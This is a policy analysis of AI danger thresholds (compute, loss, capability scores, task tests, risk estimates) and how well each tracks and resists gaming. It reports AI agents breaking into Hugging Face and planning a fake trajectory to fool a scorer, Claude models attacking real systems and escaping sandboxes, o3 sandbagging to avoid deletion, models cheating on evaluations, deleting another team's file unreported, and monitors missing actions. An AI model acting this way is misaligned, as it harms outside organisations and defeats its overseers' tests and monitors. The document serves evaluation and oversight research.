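The six experts and five forecasters who reviewed Righetti's analysis broadly agreed with it, but their estimates aren't independent of it. The ranges of estimates before and after the threshold also overlap, so one person's estimate of today's risk could be higher than another's estimate of the risk with much more capable AI.

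Righetti calculates that crossing the threshold would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion, and concludes that this would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. This conclusion depends on valuing each statistical death at about $8 million; at half that value, the total would be $50 billion. It also depends on applying OpenAI's definition to an average over many years, most of which would have no epidemic. The definition covers only the size of the harm, so readers can't tell from it whether a 1% yearly chance of a much larger disaster would qualify.

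### The case against relying on the numbers

Forecasters get almost no chance to learn from their mistakes about rare events. If the true yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 97%. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. A decade without an epidemic would therefore barely help forecasters decide which estimate was right. By contrast, a rise in common cyberattacks from one success a year to three would show up in incident records within several years, but only after the victims had suffered the losses.

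Averaging experts' estimates doesn't resolve their disagreements about how the world works. In SaferAI's pilot, the average would have fallen between the two groups' estimates, at a figure that neither group believed. Experts can also agree and be wrong, as the laboratory trial showed.

Calculations can make weak evidence look strong, too. A figure like 1.05% seems more scientific than "significant assistance", even if both come from the same guess, and people may later see the figure without the range around it. The risk of misleading people is greater when a developer that benefits from low estimates also chooses the experts, scenarios and starting values.

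Even a good estimate of risk wouldn't show how much risk is acceptable. Regulators in other fields have looked at the risks people already accept, such as driving, or copied limits from other industries. Maritime regulators tried to weigh deaths against benefits. They used the aviation industry's revenue to estimate how much benefit society expects in return for each death, then applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work well for AI, because company revenue wouldn't include many of AI's benefits, such as scientific discoveries.

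They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limits. Jackson and colleagues likewise call this a societal choice rather than a statistical one. Most people exposed to cyberattacks or epidemics have no say in whether a company releases a model, and public opinion may take a long time to change the rules.

### The estimate inside every other threshold

Supporters of risk thresholds reply that every other kind of threshold already relies on an unstated estimate of risk. A company that requires stronger safeguards once a model succeeds in three of 30 simulated attacks has decided that two successes are tolerable. A legislature that sets a threshold at 10^25 operations instead of 10^24 has made a similar decision. Neither can justify its number without some belief about how much harm would follow on each side of it.

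This reply is convincing against anyone who rejects risk estimates altogether. It also answers part of the objection about who decides, since companies already choose how much risk the public will bear whenever they release a model. But it shows only that people who set thresholds can't avoid judging risk, not that their judgment is accurate enough to decide each release. A capability test at least gives roughly the same result when another evaluator repeats it, while a second panel of experts might give a risk estimate 200 times as high.

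Nuclear regulators had a similar argument over the first thorough estimate of the probability of reactor accidents, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Critics attacked the numbers, and the commission withdrew part of its support for the study in early 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. But the structure of the analysis was useful even though the totals were doubtful. The study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the enormous failures that regulators had worried about, and the accident developed from just such faults.

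AI researchers have less evidence to work with than nuclear engineers, who could measure how often valves and pumps failed. Unlike equipment, attackers also change their behavior when defenses improve. The SaferAI pilot was still useful because it found that experts disagreed about how to interpret hacking puzzles, and evaluators can use that disagreement to choose which test to build next.

The reply therefore supports indirect use much better than direct use. A regulator could publish a risk limit, the risk model that connects it to a capability, and the range of expert estimates, and then have developers test for the capability. Critics could challenge each assumption, and the regulator could move the capability threshold when a new trial or a wave of attacks showed that an assumption was wrong. Developers would not need a new forecast of rare disasters before each release, but they would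 need to know which safeguards the risk model assumed. If a country stopped screening DNA orders, for example, an AI model that had been below the risk limit could suddenly exceed it.

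## Do these measures track real danger?

An AI model causes harm through a chain of steps. Computing power and data produce general ability, which usually brings specific dangerous abilities, such as breaking into networks. These abilities then have to work against real targets, and using them successfully has to cause damage. Each of the six measures assesses a different step in this chain.

| Measure | Place on the chain | What it leaves unproved |
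|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Inputs | That the computing produced an able model, and every later step |
| Pretraining loss | Between inputs and general ability | That better text prediction becomes skill after post-training |
| Composite capability score | General ability | That the dangerous ability rose along with the others |
| Cognitive demands | Between general ability and a specific dangerous one | That a model able to meet each demand can do the whole task |
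| End-to-end task success | Specific dangerous ability | That the model would succeed against real targets, and that anyone would try |
| Estimated harm | Damage | That the experts judged all the earlier steps correctly |

Uncertainty grows with each step between a measure and actual damage. As an invented example, suppose each step in the chain has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it, where 1 is a perfect match, and depends only on that step. The correlations then multiply. End-to-end task success, two steps from damage, would have a correlation with damage of 0.64, a composite score 0.51, and training compute 0.41. A correlation of 0.41 is enough to help pick out models worth testing, but many of the models trained with the most compute would be harmless.

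Company thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks mostly assume that harm starts with a person who wants to cause it. But in several incidents in 2026, AI agents attacked real organizations that nobody had asked them to attack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a secret string called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't let anyone in.

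*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next during six days at OpenAI. The company had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal repository, where they could see traces of each other's activity. One agent turned the repository into a message board, which about 1,200 agents eventually used to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

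Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also read the record of their actions to check that they had used the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to fool it. They turned to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, hoping that records of other ExploitGym runs would show how the scoring worked.

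On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next morning, it found that uploading a malicious dataset could make the company's server reveal unrelated data. By the afternoon, another agent was running its own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but more than 90% of those already established on the board joined in.

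About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cyber safeguards OpenAI had turned off for the test. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. They could not rule out that the model had misled them about an attack it had taken part in.

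### Claude models on the open internet

Anthropic's incidents each involved a single agent. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of them in July, and a longer Anthropic assessment added a fourth in September. In each incident, a Claude model had to retrieve a flag in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

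Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main repository for Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into a real system and stopped when it realized the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

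Anthropic at first considered these incidents mainly operational failures, because the models had often written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence selectively to keep going. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original attack and added clearer signs that the internet was real, its behavior hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

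Something similar happened when the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, although the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations.

### Ability does not explain the differences

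These attacks required considerable ability, but ability doesn't explain why some models attacked and others didn't. Anthropic gave eight models coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking out of their sandbox, the isolated environment they worked in. The table shows how often each model tried to break out.

| Model | Runs with an escape attempt |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% |
| Mythos 5 | 59% |
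| Opus 4.6 | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% |

The newest models tried least often, although newer models are generally more capable. A threshold based on ability would therefore have ranked several of these models in the wrong order for this danger.

Another experiment comes closer to holding ability constant. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with easy steps, to measure willingness instead of skill. None of the eight models carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to be more willing to cheat for rewards carried it out in 38% of runs. The two versions of Opus 4.8 presumably had the same pretraining loss, so both would have fallen on the same side of a loss limit.

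Ordinary product decisions can also affect a model's disposition. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only one on tasks that rewarded respecting boundaries. It released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference between the two. Anthropic now considers this choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehavior.

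These comparisons come from simulations, and Anthropic is unsure how well they predict real-world behavior. A model that correctly recognizes a simulation may be doing nothing wrong when it attacks. Still, the difference between 0% and 38% for two versions of the same model is hard to dismiss.

### What each measure would have signaled

Training compute, pretraining loss and composite scores would probably have correctly identified most of these models as advanced enough to need close testing. But the incidents happened during testing, so a rule that required more cyber tests without better isolation could have made such incidents more likely.

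Measuring loss might have added Pachocki's more specific warning about reasoning that monitors cannot read. But unreadable reasoning was not the main obstacle to noticing the Hugging Face attack, since the agents wrote down much of their plan. One discussed creating a "sanitized fake trajectory" to deceive the scoring program.

An ability profile could have shown that a model was likely to fail an ExploitGym task that evaluators had rated, but not that the model would respond by attacking a different company. Evaluators can rate the demands of an attack only after they have thought of it, and the 18 scales don't cover a model's willingness to ignore its instructions.

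Full-task tests would have given the most relevant warning. Claude Mythos Preview had completed a whole simulated network attack in April, three months before the break-in, so evaluators already knew that some models could carry out long attacks. But OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical for cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed every attempt at the UK institute's hardest range, yet copies of it took part in the Hugging Face attack. The targets differed, and most of the attackers were copies of another model, but failing a hard test alone is still not good evidence that a model can't contribute to a real attack.

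A risk estimate could in principle have included everything that went wrong, but only if its designers had thought of this kind of incident. SaferAI's formula for cyberattacks starts with the number of attackers. The Hugging Face attack had no human attacker, so that formula would have put the expected loss at zero. SaferAI designed it for misuse, and an estimate of accidents would need different factors:

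expected intrusions = test runs × chance that isolation fails × chance that the model attacks an outside system

With invented figures of 50,000 runs, a 1% chance of failed isolation and a 20% chance of an attack, the formula gives 100 expected intrusions. If engineers reduced isolation failures to 0.01%, the expected number would fall to one, even though the model had not changed.

Nobody had good values for these factors before July, and even a carefully built risk model can leave out the scenario that occurs first. Few people seem to have expected an attack like the Hugging Face one. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls it "a major warning shot".

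### Why a group can do more than its best member

All six measures usually describe a single model, and most tests run one copy of it on each task. Wijk and colleagues think the agents at OpenAI reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful for the others. For example, several tried to shut down their target programs to see whether an easier version would load instead.

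Agents that share discoveries can be much more likely to succeed than the same number of agents making separate attempts. Suppose an attack requires two discoveries, and each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of making each one. A single agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making both. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them makes both is about 0.12%. If they share what they find, two different agents can supply the two discoveries, and the chance rises to about 49%.

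Running the test 1,200 times on isolated agents would still badly underestimate what the group can do, because the formula for repeated attempts doesn't account for one agent continuing from another's success.

The evidence from July has limits. The agents never found a general way to fool the scoring program, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. They also suspect the AI analysis may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances, and one of its researchers suggested this could explain why they followed each other's requests. A different model with the same ability might have ignored the message board.

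Evaluators could test groups by giving many agents a shared notebook and budget. Anthropic plans to add multi-agent settings to its safety tests, along with impossible tasks and runs lasting thousands of turns. A threshold based on such group tests would have to specify the number of agents and how they can communicate, because the result for ten agents might poorly predict the result for a thousand.

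### METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a rating of "low" to the risk that its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

METR gave its assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of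 the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because of limited ability, so ability tests are important to its reasoning. But those limits are getting harder to establish. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on what the model could do. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fit the existing trend. If tests can't establish a model's limits, this argument for low risk depends increasingly on extrapolation.

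Anthropic's September experiments support METR's doubts about detection. One of the company's monitors, which reviews actions after they occur, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, apparently because the model's written reasoning described everything as simulated. When researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Harmful behavior can also be very rare on average but common in particular conditions. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found six runs involved in its first three incidents. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of including one. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a simulated task with no permitted solution, the model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether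 it was real. Its audits before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe.

### Test scores and misuse outside the laboratory

The best way to check a danger threshold would be to systematically compare test scores with later misuse, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Jackson and colleagues find that many cyber thresholds rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with little connection to real-world evidence.

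Two cases from 2025 allow a rough comparison. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organizations in a month. In the second, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign, according to an Anthropic investigation reported in November 2025. No model completed the UK institute's simulated attack on a weakly defended company until April 2026. A threshold that required completing that simulation would have been crossed at least five months after the espionage campaign.

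The comparison is loose because the spies could choose their targets and people did the remaining work. But it supports the objection that a model can become dangerous before it can finish an operation alone.

In biology, by contrast, test scores can overstate danger. OpenAI's o3 outscored expert virologists on written questions, but models from the same year did not help more novices finish the core tasks in the laboratory trial. Since test scores can understate danger in another field, a single correction for all of them wouldn't work.

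Companies' reports on misuse could eventually supply better evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, fraud and biology. Such reports cover only the misuse a company noticed. To test a threshold, researchers would also need to know which model each attacker used, how that model scored before release, and how often people tried the same thing and failed.

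### Is the problem the measures or relying on one of them?

One conclusion from 2026 is that ability is the wrong thing to measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had argued in January that testing models in isolation is not enough, because risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and the way a company is run. It calls the mistake of treating one part as if it represented the whole an "abstraction error". The incidents fit this description well, since the shared software repository and the wrongly configured network were not properties of any model, and no ability score would have revealed them.

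This argument also affects risk estimates, which are supposed to include safeguards. Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in the automated filters meant to block help with known chemical and biological weapons, and then raised its past rating of that risk. Any earlier estimate that assumed the filters were working would have been too low, although the models had not changed.

Ability is necessary for serious harm but not sufficient. The agents that METR tested in 2023 could complete only the easiest replication tasks, and would probably have done little damage even with a message board and an open internet connection. None of the incidents came close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so missing them doesn't mean that a threshold for catastrophes has failed.

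The second conclusion is more convincing, but it justifies only some of the ways companies use these measures. A low score can support the claim that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, if evaluators tested it well and allowed for groups of agents, but a high score is much weaker evidence of how likely the model is to cause one. As more models pass the ability thresholds, the differences in risk between them will depend increasingly on their dispositions, their safeguards and the systems they can reach.

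Anthropic's failed audits show that tests of disposition are not ready to replace ability tests. Inspectors can already examine some of the other factors directly. For example, before a company runs ten thousand copies of a supposedly isolated agent, they could check whether it can reach the internet. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was an early attempt to assess companies more broadly. It examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead of judging a single model at release.

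## How each measure can be gamed

A measure that tracks danger well may stop doing so once a company's release plans depend on it, because people can then gain by changing the number without changing the danger. Developers normally want high benchmark scores to attract customers, but a danger threshold gives them a reason to want low ones. The model can also distort a result by holding back or cheating. A limit can push even honest companies toward methods it doesn't cover.

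### What developers can choose

A developer that reported a false compute count could be exposed by its cloud provider's billing records. It runs less risk by moving work outside the count, for example by distilling a larger model. Epoch AI notes that Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth. The Chinese model Kimi K2 was trained partly in environments that other models had generated, including the tools, tasks and grading rules. These are ordinary ways to build a better model, so a regulator can't treat them as signs of evasion.

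Suppose a company plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. It could cut the run to 9 × 10^24 FLOP and use the remaining 3 × 10^24 to train a better reward model, since the European Commission doesn't count that compute. If the better reward model made up for the shorter run, the official figure would fall by a quarter but the model would be just as dangerous.

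The easiest way to game a limit on pretraining loss is to change the test text. Suppose companies agree not to let loss fall below 0.85, and a model has a loss of 0.6 on code and 1.0 on old letters. On a sample with equal amounts of each, its loss is 0.80, which breaks the limit. If only a quarter of the sample is code, its loss is 0.90, which is allowed.

Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways a developer could lower its model's composite score. It could make the model worse at everything, or only at the benchmark that reduces the total most, which is GPQA-diamond in their formula. The invented model that scored 1.60 would fall below GPT-4o's line if it lost 19 percentage points on that benchmark. Testing in stages makes the measure even easier to game, because a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The invented model scored 70%, so losing just over five points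 would exempt it.

A threshold written as an ability profile has a similar weakness. A model must meet every demand to cross it, so a developer could keep a model below the threshold by lowering a single ability. The invented Model B had an ability of 4.2 at identifying relevant information, and the task demanded 4. Lowering that ability by 0.3 would put the model below the threshold but reduce its average over the four scales by less than 0.1.

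Developers can also define a whole task too narrowly. A company might promise to act when its model takes over a network "without human help", then exclude a run because an employee restarted a crashed program. It could also give the model poor tools or stop the test early.

Risk estimates are the easiest to adjust because they multiply several uncertain factors. If a developer chooses a value 30% below the best guess for each of four factors, the estimated harm falls by 76%. Each choice could look reasonable to a reviewer who examined it separately.

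These measures can be gamed without deliberate dishonesty. Employees will probably check an alarming result for mistakes but may not check a reassuring one. This is a serious problem because, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), most public data on the safety of AI models comes from developers' own evaluations.

Outside testers often depend on the developer too. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, and that it understood the review to cover confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

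### Countermeasures

Hobbhahn and colleagues would have the regulator specify exactly how developers run each test, which would leave little room for weak elicitation. On the question-and-answer benchmarks, for example, the model would reason step by step without worked examples, and developers would average three runs on most of the tests.

Tests of agents are harder to standardize because the results depend on the software around the model. The study specifies only basic tools: a command line, a way to run Python, and a text editor. These tools are enough to compare a model with a reference model that has the same ones, but not to show what an attacker could do with better ones.

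Developers who assess their own models need access to the test questions, but they could then train a model to do well or badly on them. The study's proposal would forbid this and let the regulator check for it with a hidden set of similar questions. Suppose a model gets 62% on 200 public questions and 74% on 200 equally hard hidden ones. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the regulator would have good reason to investigate. A three-point gap would occur by chance about half the time, but it could be enough to move a borderline model below the threshold.

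Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, mentions AI Luminate, a set of safety tests that mixes public and private prompts to prevent gaming. But a regulator that sends private questions to a developer's servers gives the developer a chance to record them, so the regulator would need new questions each time or its own copy of the model. Vanschoren also warns that skilled adversaries may get around any fixed benchmark, and recommends adding red-teaming, in which experts search for dangerous behavior.

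Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator's result override the developer's if the regulator follows the developer's stated methods and gets a substantially better result. This should deter developers from reporting false results, provided the regulator has the staff and access to repeat the test. But it doesn't help when the developer openly uses weak methods that the rules allow.

The study also relies on whistleblowers and reputation. Statistics can show that a score is suspicious, while an employee may know whether someone lowered it on purpose. Reputation matters because customers may avoid a model that scores badly. A regulator could also compare the scores in a company's advertising with those in its official filings. Neither reputation nor this comparison helps much with a model the company uses only internally, since the company isn't trying to attract customers with it.

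### Models that hold back

Even an honest developer can get a false result if the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy overview, describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. The two companies gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately failed. The note gave o3 an unusually clear reason to fail, so the experiment shows that a model can sandbag but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

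A model that sandbags only during tests has to recognize them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models by asking each to sort 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions into tests (413 of them) and real use. On a scale where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1, the results ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors, and today's leading models are newer than those tested.

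Models might not recognize tests as well when nobody asks them to, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which the study didn't check. A model that sandbags on other tests could also sandbag on this one.

It is less clear whether recognizing a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an earlier study in which making models more or less aware of a test changed their safety-related behavior, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. It describes another in which adding or removing a model's written remarks about being in a test had at most small effects on its answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research suggesting that the ability to recognize a test and the ability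 to act on that recognition vary independently.

The uncertainty alone can make a test unusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether an advanced model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

Much of this research is about models' behavior rather than their capabilities, so it matters most for judging a model's disposition. But sandbagging could affect any capability threshold that depends on a model's answers or actions, including composite scores, ability profiles and whole-task tests. It can't affect a compute count, and it probably has little effect on pretraining loss, since developers can measure loss before they train the model to pursue goals.

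### Models that cheat

Cheating, by contrast, makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines how often models broke the rules of its cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems that were not the target. Every model tried to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports rates for the five models ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

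AISI found no clear relationship between models' cheating and their ability. When it asked the models about their cheating, less than half of the answers described it as wrong, and the models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI's staff check the records by hand before publishing capability results. To the best of AISI's knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated those results.

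Cheating can inflate scores substantially when evaluators don't check for it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. On average, the models recorded success in 41.5% of runs but succeeded without cheating in only 26.1%. The average would therefore exceed a 30% threshold only if successes achieved by cheating were counted.

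METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon depended on how it treated the model's cheating. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which allows a broader comparison. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, says the cheating test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The table combines rates from Gray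 Swan and InternetUA.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating at these rates can make recorded success rates misleading. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each recorded success in 80% of runs on some test and cheated as often as they did in Gray Swan's scenarios. Astra would have succeeded without cheating in at least 79.2% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in between 17.2% and 37.2%, depending on how many of its attempts to cheat worked. Cheating rates vary with the task and the instructions, so evaluators can't correct other test results by subtracting Gray Swan's figures.

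A low cheating rate is also ambiguous, because a monitor can miss well-hidden cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR would be more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, but a model might still recognize that it is being tested.

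Counting every instance of cheating as failure can hide evidence of danger. A model that breaks into the scoring software during a hacking test hasn't completed the assigned task, but it has shown that it can break into software. In one faulty AISI test that had no solution, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems. For a cyber threshold, evaluators should record attacks like these separately as possible evidence of danger. Looking up the answer online is much weaker evidence.

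### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy in 1975, but the same thing can happen to AI thresholds without anyone lying or manipulating a test.

Suppose a company can gain ten points on a capability index by spending $100 million on pretraining or $130 million on reinforcement learning. Without a limit, it chooses pretraining, so its loss falls as its capability rises. Under a cap on pretraining loss, it spends the extra $30 million on reinforcement learning and gains the same ten points with no change in loss. Loss was a good guide to capability only because pretraining was cheaper. Kaplan warned that a cap would have this effect, pushing companies toward more reinforcement learning.

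The cap in this example still slows the company a little, because each improvement costs 30% more. If reinforcement learning cost ten times as much as pretraining, the cap would slow it far more. How well a limit works therefore depends largely on the price of the best substitute, which may fall as companies invest in it.

A compute threshold gives companies an incentive to distill models or let them reason longer in use. A whole-task threshold gives developers an incentive to leave a person one step that almost anyone could do, since that could keep the system below the threshold.

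Rules against gaming can reduce it but also change the form it takes. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat and warned them of the consequences, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under some of the instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web toward probing the test's software.

Training a model to score well on a cheating monitor could similarly teach it to hide its cheating. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models to keep suspicious statements out of their written reasoning, because such training would have encouraged them to conceal their intentions. If customers or regulators begin to reward low rates on Gray Swan's test, developers will also be tempted to train against whatever the test detects.

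### Who can change each measure

The table ranks the measures from hardest to easiest to game. The order is a judgment, and a regulator could change it by controlling the test conditions. Composite scores rank above whole-task tests because they combine several benchmarks, while a whole-task result can depend on one setup. Compute ranks first because the model can't affect the count. Developers can move work outside the count, but they usually have to change how they build the model to do so.

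| Measure | Who can move it | Cost of moving it | How someone might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developer | Moderate to high: the developer must redesign its training or use methods outside the count | Chip and billing records, and questions about teacher and reward models |
| Composite capability score | Developer or model | High if the model becomes worse at everything, low if it fails one benchmark | Hidden questions, a repeat test by the regulator, or higher scores in advertising |
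| End-to-end task success | Developer or model | Low: poor tools, a small budget, sandbagging or cheating | A repeat test with better tools, and a review of the model's actions |
| Cognitive demands | Developer or model | Low: one weak ability can be enough | Failures on questions that the model's other results suggest it should answer |
| Pretraining loss | Developer | Almost none | A secret shared text, or a loss that doesn't fit the model's other results |
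| Estimated harm | Developer, or anyone else who chooses the experts and assumptions | Almost none | Independent estimates, if the developer publishes its assumptions |

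## Which measures a law can use

Of the six measures, training compute is the hardest to game and the one lawmakers have used most. AI safety laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois all count training operations to help decide which models and developers they cover. A June 2026 US executive order uses tested ability instead, but the government keeps the threshold secret.

### What a legal trigger needs

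A legal trigger is the fact that makes a rule apply to a particular company or model. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the safety of advanced AI, is unusually explicit about what makes a good trigger. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will apply to them, how simple that is to work out, and whether others can verify it.

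Officials must also be able to update the trigger as the technology changes, and it must survive a challenge from a company that thinks the regulator measured its model wrongly or chose the threshold arbitrarily.

The six measures differ most in whether developers can know the result in advance and whether outsiders can check it.

| Measure | Can a developer know before training? | Can an outsider check? |
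|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes, from chip and billing records |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly, by forecasting it | Only with access to the model and a secret text |
| Composite capability score | Not reliably | Yes, by repeating the tests |
| Cognitive demands | Not reliably | Yes, by repeating the tests with the same rubrics |
| End-to-end task success | No | Yes in cybersecurity, but not safely in biology |
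| Estimated harm | No | Only the assumptions |

Compute is also the easiest measure to defend in a dispute. A company can challenge its compute count only by disputing the arithmetic or the records. It can challenge a benchmark score by objecting to the questions, the prompts, the software around the model or the number of attempts, and it can challenge a risk estimate by hiring experts who reach a different one.

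*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, calls compute one of the best available triggers, as long as crossing the threshold only leads to closer scrutiny and the threshold can be updated. The article adds that courts could use compute even without a statutory threshold. In a negligence case, for example, a very large training run could be evidence that the developer should have foreseen the harm.

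### Europe's rebuttable presumption

Under Article 51 of the European Union's *AI Act*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators assess with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities, so it uses training compute as evidence that a model meets the legal test.

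Article 52 requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold. They can dispute the presumption by including evidence that the model exceptionally does not pose systemic risk, but the stricter rules apply if the evidence doesn't persuade the Commission. The developer therefore has the burden of proof unless the model is below the threshold, in which case the Commission has to show that it belongs in the category.

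A composite score could be useful evidence in such a dispute. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is above the compute threshold but scored well below GPT-4o, so the developer of a model like it could argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission would have to repeat the tests, because a developer seeking an exemption has a reason to want a low score.

The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to designate a model below the threshold. These include the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results and its number of users. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider six months after the designation.

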